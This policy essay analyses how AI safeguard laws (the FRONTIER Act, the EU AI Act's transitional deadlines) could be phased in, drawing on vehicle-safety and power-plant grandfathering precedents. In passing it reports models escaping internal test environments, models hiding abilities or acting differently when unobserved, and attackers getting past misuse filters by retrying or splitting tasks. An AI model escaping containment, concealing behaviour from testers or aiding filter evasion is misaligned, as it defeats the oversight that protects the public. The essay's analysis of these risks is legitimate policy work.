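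Anthropic's charts include three models, from August, September and November 2026, that it had not released by 5 December. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. The data OpenAI published in November also included an unreleased model. Legal duties that begin at release therefore do not cover some of the most advanced models at both companies.

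An AI model used only inside the company that developed it could still do harm, unlike a car prototype, which poses little danger on a test track. The model may already be writing the company's software and helping to design its successor, and it may have access to systems that outsiders don't. Thieves could steal its weights, an employee could misuse it, or it could act against its developer's wishes.

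Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. A company could therefore use a model throughout its business for a year, and let outside experts test it, without having to produce a transparency report. The EU's duties depend on placing a model on the market. The AI Act's preamble generally excludes a model that a firm uses only in internal processes, unless that use is essential to a product or service it provides to others or affects people's rights. It is debatable whether this exclusion covers an unreleased model that writes much of the code for a company's public products.

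The American rules cover internal use in other ways. Under the bill, a large developer's framework must explain how it decides whether to use a model internally, and the developer must regularly send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks. California requires developers to send similar summaries to its Office of Emergency Services. The bill's emergency powers would also cover internal use.

These summaries are weaker than a duty that applies before use begins. A developer could start using a new model the day after sending one summary and not report on it for nearly three months. Anthropic produced at least two of the models in its charts within a period of that length. The duty also covers only large developers' models above 10²⁶ operations, so it has the same gaps as the compute and revenue tests. A regulator could instead require a notice when a developer first gives a model to staff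 outside the team that trains and tests it, which is a more definite event than "internal use".

### Federal legislation in December 2026

Several federal proposals would override state laws, but they differ in scope and duration. In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have blocked state rules for three years, and that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft came soon after Illinois passed its own bill.

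The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, is narrower in scope but has no three-year limit. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. States could still protect minors, regulate how businesses use AI, enforce general laws and set rules for their own purchases. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois measures as targets.

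The bill sets no separate start date for its override of state law, so the override would presumably apply on enactment, while large developers would have a year before they needed a federal framework. California could therefore lose the power to enforce its framework duty up to a year before the federal duty began. The word "new" might exempt existing duties, but that reading is hard to reconcile with the sponsors' stated targets. Congress could avoid the gap by letting each state duty lapse only when its federal replacement takes effect.

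In September, senators were working on a different draft that would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. That draft would have given the federal government a larger role than the FRONTIER Act does, since the Act's emergency orders require an imminent catastrophic risk.

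Two days after that report, ten House members from both parties, including Obernolte and Lori Trahan, urged House leaders to advance AI legislation. Their letter, which Trahan published with *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), followed the attacks on Hugging Face. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November and said the full text would come later, so the July dates and thresholds may change.

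The July bill also had little time left. It will lapse if it has not passed when the old Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to introduce it again. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and take control in January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). New York's law is due to start on 1 January 2027.

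## Setting lead times and steps for an AI safeguard

The frontier AI laws of 2025 and 2026 set a date for each duty, and none raises a required share year by year as the stability control rule did. A regulator could still introduce an AI safeguard in steps, but it would have to choose what to count and then decide how long each step should last.

### What could replace the yearly percentage

The most literal way to apply a percentage requirement to AI is to count the share of a developer's models that have the safeguard. Anthropic launched new Claude models on 12 dates between 5 February and 9 November 2026. Under the 55 percent that NHTSA required in the first year of stability control, seven of those 12 launches would have needed the safeguard. A developer would probably leave it off its most capable models, where a filter would lose the most business, or release several small protected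 models to raise its percentage.

It is also unclear what counts as one model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, reports that Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos lacks them and goes only to authorised organisations. A regulator could count them as two models or as one that is half protected. Counting models makes most sense for safeguards that a developer can add only through training, such as removing hazardous material from the data. Even then, it would be simpler to cover every model whose pre-training starts after a given date.

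Share of usage is a better measure when one model handles most of the traffic. A regulator could count requests, users or tokens, but would have to rely on the developer's own logs. A developer could also inflate the protected share with automated traffic from protected products. The measure suits harms that build up over many uses. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) describe a watermark in text from Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Readers benefit more if 80 percent of AI text carries a mark than if 40 percent does, even though a forger will choose an unmarked tool.

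Several AI laws already use developer size, measured by revenue or spending. A company could stay below the threshold by moving research into a separate firm. Size is a suitable basis for phasing in duties with a high fixed cost, such as a yearly outside audit. It is a poor reason to delay a misuse filter, because even a small developer can offer a dangerous model to the whole world, whereas a small carmaker given extra time puts few unprotected cars on the road.

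A regulator could also start with the worst hazards, much as Consumers Union wanted stability control on sport utility vehicles first. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed mandatory testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Starting with the worst hazards suits misuse filters, which already work by topic. Developers could game this approach by classifying a borderline use as harmless, and users could get around it by splitting a dangerous task into innocent-looking questions.

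A regulator could also phase in a safeguard by making the standard stricter over time. NHTSA did this in the side-impact rule by limiting the pole test to a narrow range of speeds during the phase-in. For a filter, the regulator could measure how often skilled testers get forbidden help within a fixed number of tries, and lower the permitted rate at each step. A developer might game this test by training its filter on the known attacks, or by blocking so much that nothing harmful gets through. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) cites Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests as an example of a firm gaming a precise rule. The test therefore needs attacks that developers have not seen and a limit on how many harmless requests the filter blocks. With those additions, this approach suits both misuse filters and weight security.

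A capability threshold ties the duty to an event. If the law sets a calendar date *C*, and the developer wants to release its first model above the threshold on date *R*, the duty applies from

min(*C*, *R*)

so the threshold can bring the duty forward but never delay it. Amodei made a related proposal in November 2026: block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds until their safeguards have improved to match. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that he preferred this to limiting computing power because it rewards developers for building safer technology.

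Capability thresholds suit weight security and other protections that matter more as models grow stronger. A developer could avoid triggering a threshold by testing half-heartedly or by stopping development just below it. Regulators also cannot rely on product names to judge capability. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 three weeks after Fable 5.1 and described Opus, the cheaper model, as performing at Fable's level on most work.

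### Why credits fail against an attacker who can choose

Vehicle credits let a firm that equips extra cars in one year equip fewer in the next. This works because the harm from unequipped cars adds up. If *N* cars each have a fatal risk *r* without the device, and the device removes a fraction *e* of that risk, expected deaths are

*N* × *r* × (1 − *e* × *s*)

where *s* is the equipped share. Each extra equipped car lowers the total by the same amount, so a surplus in one year can make up for a shortfall in another. A driver who is about to skid does not first go looking for a car without stability control.

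Someone who wants help with a cyberattack may well look for an unprotected model. Suppose 1,000 people each try once to get forbidden help from a developer's models, and the developer's filter stops 99 percent of the attempts it covers.

| Usage the filter covers | Successes if attackers are spread like ordinary users | Successes if all attackers find the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
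| 55% | 456 | 1,000 |
| 75% | 258 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 60 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 |

At 95 percent coverage, the filter appears to remove 94 percent of misuse, but it removes none if every attacker uses the uncovered 5 percent. Real cases will usually fall between the two columns. If only one attacker in five finds the gap, 95 percent coverage still lets about 248 attackers through, four times as many as the average suggests. For a biological weapon, one success could be a catastrophe that protecting other conversations would not offset.

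Credits are also a problem because they would let a developer earn an exemption on this year's model and use it on next year's more capable one. A filter becomes more important as the model behind it improves, whereas stability control is about as useful on a 2009 car as on a 2010 car.

A gap in safeguard coverage matters less if the model it exposes is too weak to do serious damage. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent queries on some risky topics to a less capable model, Opus 4.8. A regulator could therefore exclude weak models when calculating coverage and require full coverage of the rest.

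Full coverage is still not enough if an attacker can keep trying. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a filter stops 99 percent of attempts, an attacker has about a 10 percent chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts and a 63 percent chance in a hundred. In earlier tests, skilled attackers had roughly even odds of success with ten attempts, which corresponds to about 7 percent per attempt. These calculations are only a rough guide because real attackers learn from their failures, but they show why developers need to close abusive accounts as well as improve their filters.

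### How many models fit into a three-year ramp

Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list 11 model launch dates from 5 February to 7 October 2026, and Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. The number of generations in a three-year ramp depends on what counts as a generation.

| What counts as a generation | Launches | Average gap | Generations in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any launch date | 12 from February to November 2026 | 25 days | About 43 |
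| A new version of Opus | 5 from February to September 2026 | 57 days | About 19 |
| A new version of Fable | 3 from June to November 2026 | 77 days | About 14 |
| A new whole number for Opus | Opus 4 to Opus 5 | 14 months | 2 or 3 |

The first row includes small, cheap models as well as the strongest, so it overstates the pace of the frontier. The last row is the most cautious and leaves out every upgrade before Opus 5. Its date for Opus 4, 22 May 2025, comes from *Claude Opus 4.6*, a page on a personal website. All four rows assume the pace will continue, which Anthropic's recent delays make less certain.

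Even by the cautious count, a model that was new when the ramp began would be two or three generations old by the end, and it may be withdrawn before then. Anthropic withdrew Opus 4.1 from its developer platform on 5 August 2026, a year after launching it.

Stability control had a long phase-in mainly because carmakers redesign their vehicles slowly, a constraint AI developers don't share. An AI developer has a chance to add a safeguard every few months, and it can often move a filter from one hosted model to the next. Inventing a new safeguard may still take longer than 57 days.

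Amodei has also proposed a lead time that would restart with each major advance. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop its successor. Anthropic itself will try 14 days. A 60-day wait could noticeably slow a developer's research, since it is slightly longer than the average gap between Opus versions in 2026. A 14-day wait would fit easily between releases.

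### The work that does take time

Research is the hardest part to schedule, because a legislature can require a developer to look for a better filter but can't guarantee that one will be found by June. A law that sets a standard nobody can yet meet in effect bans release until somebody meets it, which may be what legislators want for a sufficiently dangerous model.

Test methods take months to develop even when the research exists. Someone has to write realistic tasks, try them on several models and replace attacks that become public. The regulator needs to start this work well before developers have to pass the test, or it will have to delay the duty, as the EU did with its high-risk rules.

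Auditors are scarce partly because the skills they need are rare. Testing for biological misuse requires people who know both biology and AI and whom developers trust with their secrets. Suppose six developers each release six models a year, and each model needs five specialists for six weeks. That is 1,080 person-weeks of work a year, or about 24 full-time specialists. A workforce that small could easily be overwhelmed if all six developers had the same deadline.

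Security measures that require construction should have longer lead times than those that require only software changes. A company can restrict who has access to a model's weights fairly quickly, while rebuilding a data centre to keep out a foreign intelligence service could take years.

Developers can finish some of this work sooner by putting more people on it. Nolan reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in the months before November, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. If a developer requests more time, the regulator should therefore ask how many people are doing the work.

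### Which safeguards are ready

Incident reporting could start almost at once. California already requires it, and New York soon will. The developer needs someone on duty and a clear definition of an incident, and the government needs a secure place to receive reports. Detecting incidents is harder than reporting them. According to CyberScoop, over the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped their internal test environments, sometimes breaking into real systems. A reporting deadline that runs from when the developer learns of an incident does little if the developer's monitoring is poor. A law could require reporting to begin within a few months and give developers longer to meet a standard for detection.

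Misuse filters work well enough to use now, but perhaps not well enough for the next models. Anthropic relied on them to offer Fable 5 to the public in June and described Fable 5.2's safeguards as strong in November. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, improved. CyberScoop quotes him as saying they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require." Eadicicco (2026) also reported the pause in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause is separate from the delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model.

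The pause is good evidence that a filter can be ready for one model and inadequate for its successor. It is weaker evidence about how long improving the filters will take, since Amodei tied the pause to their state and gave no end date. Anthropic also set the standard itself, and another company with the same results might have released its models. A regulator could reasonably require filters now, but should expect to keep tightening the test they must pass.

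Companies can already take ordinary precautions to secure model weights, such as limiting access and hiring outsiders to attempt a break-in. Protection against the most capable attackers is much less certain. Nolan reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model partly to tighten security around the weights, even though it had already strengthened its defences. In June, Amodei had called for AI companies to work with the government against major threats, which suggests that he did not expect them to manage alone. A schedule could require protection against ordinary criminals first and against well-funded state groups later, with the second requirement taking effect sooner if a model reaches a capability threshold.

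Tests for hidden misbehaviour, which check whether a model conceals its abilities or behaves differently when it detects no sign of being watched, are the least ready. Models increasingly recognise tests, so a good score may show only that the model recognised the test. Researchers may eventually be able to check for hidden misbehaviour by examining a model's internal workings. Until then, a law could require developers to run the tests, publish the methods and give outside experts access, without treating a pass as proof of safety. Anthropic has voluntarily begun giving such access to evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, who work inside the company.

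### Broad principles first, detailed rules later

Because some safeguards are changing quickly, Schuett and colleagues propose starting with broad principles and turning them into more specific rules as practice matures. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle, for example, while a 70-mile-an-hour speed limit is a rule. The first principle for AI might require developers to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent experts would closely monitor how each company interpreted it, and regulators would urgently hire people who could judge the results.

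Part of the paper's argument is that developers employ many of the leading safety researchers, so they are better placed than officials to invent good methods. Officials may still recognise a bad safety plan, even if they could not have written a good one. Precise rules written too early would also discourage developers from trying better methods. For misuse in particular, the paper recommends setting an objective, such as resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), and leaving the method open. It accepts that some duties, such as reporting particular facts about a model, can be precise from the start.

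Critics object that nobody can enforce a vague duty. If a regulator accuses a developer of taking an unacceptable risk, the developer can produce its own experts to say the risk was acceptable. The regulator must then win a technical argument at the stage when it has the fewest experts and the least information. Schuett and colleagues concede much of this. They describe principles as harder to verify, more expensive to enforce and less certain for the companies that must follow them. They also think the handful of large companies at the frontier can cope with the uncertainty, which is plausible for Anthropic and OpenAI but less so for a new competitor.

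Amodei drew a different conclusion from the same lack of knowledge, arguing in June 2026 that detailed legislation in 2023 and 2024 would probably have imposed pointless work and missed the most important risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results, and only later called for binding tests. A disclosure requirement is easier to enforce than a duty to be safe, but a company can comply with it and still keep using a weak procedure.

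Vehicle law offers a compromise. NHTSA's standards must use objective terms, so it cannot just tell carmakers to make their cars reasonably stable. For crash tests, it specifies the speed, the obstacle and the dummies but lets carmakers choose the equipment that passes, so Schuett and colleagues are only half right to class these tests as regulation by principle. An AI regulator could likewise set the permitted failure rate for filters and let developers decide how to achieve it.

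Until the regulator has such a test, it could require each developer to publish a specific target and meet it. This would turn a vague duty into one that outsiders can check. The law should also set the date when a common standard will replace the developers' own targets. Otherwise the vague duty may remain in force for years because no one finishes the rules.

### An illustrative schedule for a misuse filter

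The schedule below is an illustration with invented dates and percentages. It assumes a government publishes a law on 1 July 2027 covering hosted models that can give serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

| Date | Developers | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2027 | Put a filter on every public route to every covered model, and publish a target for how well it works | Opens a secure channel for test results |
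| 1 January 2028 | Give approved outside testers access to attack the filter | Publishes a standard test |
| 1 July 2028 | Pass the test at 10% | Replaces old attacks every six months |
| 1 January 2029 | Pass the test at 2% | Reviews whether to lower the limit again |

To pass the 10 percent step, a developer must show that skilled testers, given ten tries at each forbidden task, succeed on no more than one task in ten. If tries are independent, that is a success rate of about 1 percent per try, compared with about 7 percent in the older tests. The 2 percent step requires a rate of about 0.2 percent per try. At both steps, the filter may block no more than one harmless request in a thousand.

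The safeguard has full coverage from the first step, and its requirements become stricter over time. Authorised organisations could use an unfiltered version, as they do with Mythos, if the developer checks who they are and monitors their use. Once the standard test exists, a model above a set level of dangerous ability must pass it at 2 percent before release, even if the developer wants to release the model in 2028.

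The first step takes effect after only three months because leading developers already have filters. The first pass mark applies nine months later. Over the full year, the regulator has six months to write the test, outside testers have three to learn it, and developers have three to fix the problems found. If Anthropic kept its 2026 pace, it would release about six versions of Opus in that year.

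A developer could ask for one extension of up to 90 days, for a single step. It would have to apply 60 days before the deadline with dated test results, a staffing plan and proof that it had finished everything else. The regulator would publish its decision, and the developer could not release a more capable covered model until it passed. If the regulator published the test late, the deadlines for the two pass marks would move back by the same number of days, up to six months, but the deadline for having a filter would not change. After a six-month delay, an approved outside tester would judge each developer against the developer's own published target.

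Developers could fairly object that the law sets a deadline for a research result. Anthropic has strong commercial reasons to resume releases and still gave no date, so a serious effort might miss July 2028. Developers would also worry about users the filter blocks by mistake. If a service handles 100 million requests a day, and 100 of them are dangerous, the permitted error rate allows about 100,000 wrongly blocked requests, or 1,000 for every dangerous one. Sending those users to a weaker model would reduce the harm, but that model might not be good enough for a biologist with an urgent question.

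Attackers could turn to open-weight models, which the schedule doesn't cover, and that limits the safeguard's benefit. But open-weight models have tended to trail the leading closed ones by some months, so a good filter on the newest hosted models gives hospitals, software companies and governments that much longer to prepare.

Safety advocates would object to the year without a common pass mark. They could ask why the law should permit a less careful company to continue general release when Anthropic stopped after finding its filters inadequate. They also have little reason to trust targets that developers choose for themselves. Nolan reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group, declared in November that even Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The final mark may also be far too lenient. If 50 capable groups each made ten tries at one dangerous task, a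 2 percent success rate would mean ten successes on average.

That last objection is much stronger for biological weapons than for most cyberattacks. Many cyberattacks do limited damage that victims can repair, so a filter that stops most of them is worth having while developers improve it. A single engineered pathogen could kill a great many people. The legislature could keep the phase-in for cyberattacks and, for biology, allow general release only after a model passes a much stricter test. Some useful models would then reach biologists late, or only through authorised organisations.

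## Exempting models already in use

The illustrative filter schedule would cover every hosted model with dangerous abilities, including those released before the law. US vehicle standards exempt older cars, and the EU's AI Act has similar exemptions. However, developers replace models much faster than drivers replace cars.

### Why older cars are exempt

US standards go by the date a car was built, so a dealer can still sell one built the day before a new standard applies. Under the United States Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the ban on selling non-complying vehicles also no longer applies to a vehicle once someone has bought it to use, so the owner of a 2005 car without stability control could keep or sell it after 2011.

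Cost is a large part of the reason for exempting cars already on the road, since adding stability control to a finished car may require new brakes and sensors, plus tuning for that design. Enforcing a retrofit requirement would also be harder, because NHTSA would have to reach millions of owners instead of a limited number of manufacturers.

Another argument for exemption is fairness, since the owner bought a lawful car and could not have known what the rules would be later. According to Hsu (2006), supporters made the same argument in 1977, when Congress exempted existing industrial plants from new pollution controls. They argued that governments shouldn't change the rules in the middle of the game, and that doing so would discourage investment.

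Exempting existing products can also be politically easier. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) mentions that Californian car owners successfully fought a requirement to retrofit their cars with emission controls in the 1960s. Future car buyers are much harder to organise. Established firms may even welcome strict rules for new plants because they make it more expensive for competitors to enter the market.

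*On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (Shavell 2008) gives a reason to exempt people who complied with an old rule from a new one. They would have to pay to adapt again, and the new rule would add only the benefit that their earlier compliance doesn't already provide. Suppose an old AI filter stops 90 percent of attacks and a new standard requires 95 percent. Upgrading the filter would stop five more attacks in every hundred, whereas adding a filter that meets the standard to an unprotected model would stop 95. The argument therefore supports exempting a model that already has decent safeguards, but it gives little support to exempting one that has none.

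### How an exemption keeps old products going

Stavins explains the main drawback with a simple model of a competitive industry. A firm buys a machine for a price *M*. The machine earns net revenue *NR* each year, before upkeep, and upkeep *C*(*t*) rises with its age. The firm scraps it at the age *T* when upkeep uses up all the revenue:

*C*(*T*) = *NR*

A rule that applies only to new machines raises *M*. Firms put off buying new ones until revenue rises enough to cover the higher price. Exempt machines earn the higher revenue too, so maintaining them stays profitable for longer.

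For example, suppose upkeep rises by $100 a year for every year of age, and ignore interest. A machine with price *M* then breaks even over a life of *T* = √(2*M* ÷ 100) years, so a $20,000 machine lasts 20 years and has to earn $2,000 a year. If a new rule adds $2,000 to the price, the required revenue rises to about $2,100 a year, and owners keep all their machines, including the exempt ones, for about 21 years.

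The economist Howard Gruenspecht applied this idea to cars in 1982. An owner scraps a broken car if the repair costs more than the difference between the car's value in working order and its value as scrap. If the car is worth $3,000 working and $500 as scrap, the owner won't pay $2,600 to repair it. But if higher prices for new cars raise its working value to $3,200, the repair is worthwhile and the old car stays on the road.

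Gruenspecht combined estimates of how people respond to car prices with the cost of the 1981 US limits on carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides. According to Stavins, Gruenspecht found that the limits cut new-car sales by 2 to 5 percent over five years. Because people kept their dirtier cars, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1 percent higher than they would otherwise have been for the first four years, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2 percent higher. By 1990, carbon monoxide emissions were 4.5 percent lower and hydrocarbon emissions 15 percent lower. Nitrogen oxide emissions fell throughout. These figures come from a model rather than air measurements, but they suggest that the perverse effect was small and temporary even for a product that lasts many years.

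Power plants last longer, and exempting existing ones had a larger effect. Under New Source Review, which Congress created in 1977, large new coal boilers in effect needed scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from exhaust gases. Existing boilers did not, unless their owners substantially modified them. Legislators expected these boilers to close at the usual age of about 30 years. But *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) found that more than 40 percent of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still operating in 2018.

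*Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), the published version of that study, estimates that the exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 percent, which implies a fall from about 4 percent to 1.6 percent. If those rates stayed constant, the average boiler's remaining life would rise from 25 years to more than 60. Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year. The study estimates the damage from the extra sulphur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year, compared with up to $65 billion in the 2022 version, so the damage estimate is much less certain than the finding that old boilers lasted longer.

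Economists also disagree about whether such exemptions make pollution worse than it would be with no rule. *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy* (Heutel 2010) reports simulations in which stricter standards for new plants reduced investment in new boilers but did not raise emissions. Stavins describes a 1993 study which found that regulation increased the age of power plants by more than 22 percent but mostly had no significant effect on emissions, possibly because newer plants weren't much cleaner at the time. An exemption that keeps an old product in use longer does the most harm when the replacement would have been much better.

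Stavins expects exemptions to cause the most trouble when products last a long time, technology improves quickly, and old products get worse with age. AI models have short lives, which makes the problem smaller. But safeguards are improving quickly, and an old model becomes easier to misuse as people share ways around its defences.

A newer AI model also differs from a newer boiler in being more capable, and therefore potentially more dangerous, so someone who keeps using a weak old model may pose less risk than someone who upgrades. The economic incentive could still be much the same. If a mandatory filter makes a new model slower or blocks harmless requests, customers have a reason to stay with the exempt one. Developers might also send more traffic to the exempt model to save money, as electricity companies ran their old plants harder because scrubbers were expensive to operate.

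### The EU's transitional deadlines

Article 111 of the AI Act governs products already on the market. The European Union's digital omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, rewrote part of it in July 2026.

| Product | On the market before | What its provider has to do |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text | 2 August 2026 | Mark their output by 2 December 2026 |
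| High-risk systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Comply only if the design changes significantly from that date |
| High-risk systems that act as safety parts in products | 2 August 2028 | Comply only if the design changes significantly from that date |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The same dates as other high-risk systems | Comply by 2 August 2030, even if nothing changes |

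The omnibus did not change the deadline for general-purpose models, which remains in the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Official supervision of older general-purpose models also begins in August 2027, a year later than for newer ones, according to The Star's *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect* (2025).

Marking means adding a machine-readable signal that identifies a picture or text as AI-generated. Providers of existing systems had only four months, until 2 December, to add it. The law firm Cobalt explains that nobody has to mark content already circulating before 2 August 2026, though the Commission recommends marking it where technically feasible.

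The exemption for high-risk systems is far more generous. A provider that lawfully sells even one unit before the cut-off can keep selling the same type and model without new certification, as long as the design doesn't change. A hiring system that first goes on sale on 1 December 2027 could therefore remain exempt permanently, while an identical rival launched a day later would have to comply.

US vehicle law is stricter here because it applies based on when each car was built rather than when its design was first sold. If NHTSA had used the EU's test, a carmaker could still be selling new cars without stability control, as long as it had sold the first one before the deadline and had not changed the design since.

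The omnibus enlarged the exempt group most for products. The original text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 111*, set a cut-off of 2 August 2026 for all high-risk systems. Lawmakers gave providers of these products two more years to qualify for the exemption but postponed their duties by only one year.

These exemptions do not cover practices that the Act bans outright. On 2 December 2026 the EU added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban applies to older systems too, whether they are intended to generate such material or do so foreseeably and repeatedly because their providers have not taken reasonable precautions.

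### How soon people stop using old models

Developers will withdraw many older models before the exemptions expire. OpenAI's schedule shows how much the timing depends on whether people use a model in ChatGPT or through the API, which connects the model to other firms' software.

| Model | Launched | Left ChatGPT | Due to leave OpenAI's API |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | February 2026 | January 2027 |
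| GPT-5 | August 2025 | February 2026 | December 2026 |

GPT-5 thus spent about six months in ChatGPT and will have spent 16 months in the API. Its successor, GPT-5.1, came out in November 2025 and left ChatGPT the following March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The January date for GPT-4o comes from a thread on the OpenAI Community forum. If that date holds, GPT-4o will leave the API 200 days before the EU's duties for older general-purpose models begin.

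A model that its developer has retired may still be available elsewhere. Microsoft's Azure cloud service also offers OpenAI's models and, according to the technical website Private DevOps, has its own retirement calendar. A regulator would therefore need to know everywhere a hosted model still runs before treating it as withdrawn.

OpenAI was also due to withdraw three image models on 1 December 2026, the day before the EU's marking deadline, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. The timing could be a coincidence, since OpenAI gave six months' notice in June. Still, withdrawing a model is often the cheapest way to meet a deadline.

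The effect of an exemption depends on how quickly people move to newer models. On the cut-off date, every request goes to a model that is already on the market. If the share going to those models then halves every *h* months, after *t* months it is

s(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The table compares a chat service whose users move quickly with business software whose owners are slow to change.

| Months after the cut-off | Old models' share, halving every 3 months | Old models' share, halving every 12 months |
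|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 25% | 71% |
| 12 | 6% | 50% |
| 24 | 0.4% | 25% |

The old models' total use after the cut-off comes to *h* ÷ ln 2, which is about 4.3 months' worth of the service's traffic at the faster rate and about 17 months' worth at the slower rate. By comparison, in the simplified fleet where every car lasts 15 years, the older cars would do seven and a half years' worth of the fleet's driving.

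An exemption for AI models usually exposes people for much less time than one for cars, but a much shorter exemption also covers most of that time. If use of the old models halves every three months, three-quarters of their remaining use happens in the first six months. A two-year exemption like the EU's would cover more than 99 percent of it, so it would be almost the same as a permanent one.

Real figures don't follow such a smooth curve. OpenAI (2026) reported in January that only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day, less than six months after GPT-5 replaced it. If nearly everyone had used GPT-4o before, its share had halved about every 18 days on average. Much of this decline happened because OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and let only paying subscribers choose GPT-4o. The figure may also understate interest in GPT-4o. If one user in twenty pays, 0.1 percent of all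 users is 2 percent of those who could have chosen it.

An old model's small share of ordinary use is little reassurance against deliberate misuse, because attackers can seek the model out. The risk of such misuse depends on whether the model can give them serious help and whether its developer still offers it.

### Old models that stay

Retirement schedules don't work for open-weight models, because people keep the copies they have downloaded. No central log records their requests, so nobody can check how quickly the old version's share is falling. The developer can complete its documents by the EU's 2027 deadline, but it can't make other people update their copies. The omnibus's ban on abusive images partly allows for this. When people get around a system's safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it distributed the system, including whether the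 release was open source.

Models inside other products can last a long time too. A business that has tested its software with one version may not want to repeat the tests for each new release. OpenAI lets organisations keep some older models in ChatGPT for a limited transition (*Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*). These customers have to change when the developer withdraws a hosted model, but a model stored inside a product can keep working until the product wears out.

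The comparisons with cars and coal boilers are closest here. A company might sell the first unit of a medical device with a high-risk AI system in July 2028 and keep selling the same design for eight years. If each device lasts ten years, some hospitals could still be using exempt devices in 2046. The exemption hardly matters for a chatbot, but it could leave patients with an outdated safety system for nearly two decades.

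Sometimes users keep an old model going. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then reversed the decision within 24 hours after paying customers complained, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). Users told the company that they needed more time to move their work to another model and that they liked GPT-4o's warmth. People protested again when OpenAI announced the model's final removal from ChatGPT. Critics had described a version of GPT-4o as agreeable to the point of sycophancy (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), so some of what people wanted to keep was close to what others considered a fault.

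A regulator that orders an old model's withdrawal should expect this kind of opposition. In a service with 500 million daily users, 0.1 percent of users is half a million people. Some will have good reasons to keep the old version, such as repeating a scientific analysis or finishing a project with the same tool. Giving them a few more months before the requirement applies is reasonable for most safeguards, but less so if the model can help someone make a weapon.

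### Releasing before the cut-off

An exemption for existing products gives firms a reason to release new ones early. A carmaker can build extra vehicles just before a standard applies, but it has to pay for the parts and store the cars. An AI developer can release one model before the cut-off and then serve any number of customers with it. If compliance would cost *k* a year, the exemption lasts *E* years and the firm expects to offer the model for *L* years, releasing it in time saves about

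*k* × min(*E*, *L*)

Suppose a safeguard would cost $30 million a year and the developer expects to withdraw the model after 16 months. A two-year exemption would save the developer $40 million, as much as a permanent exemption would. A four-month exemption would save $10 million, which may not be enough to justify releasing a model before it is ready.

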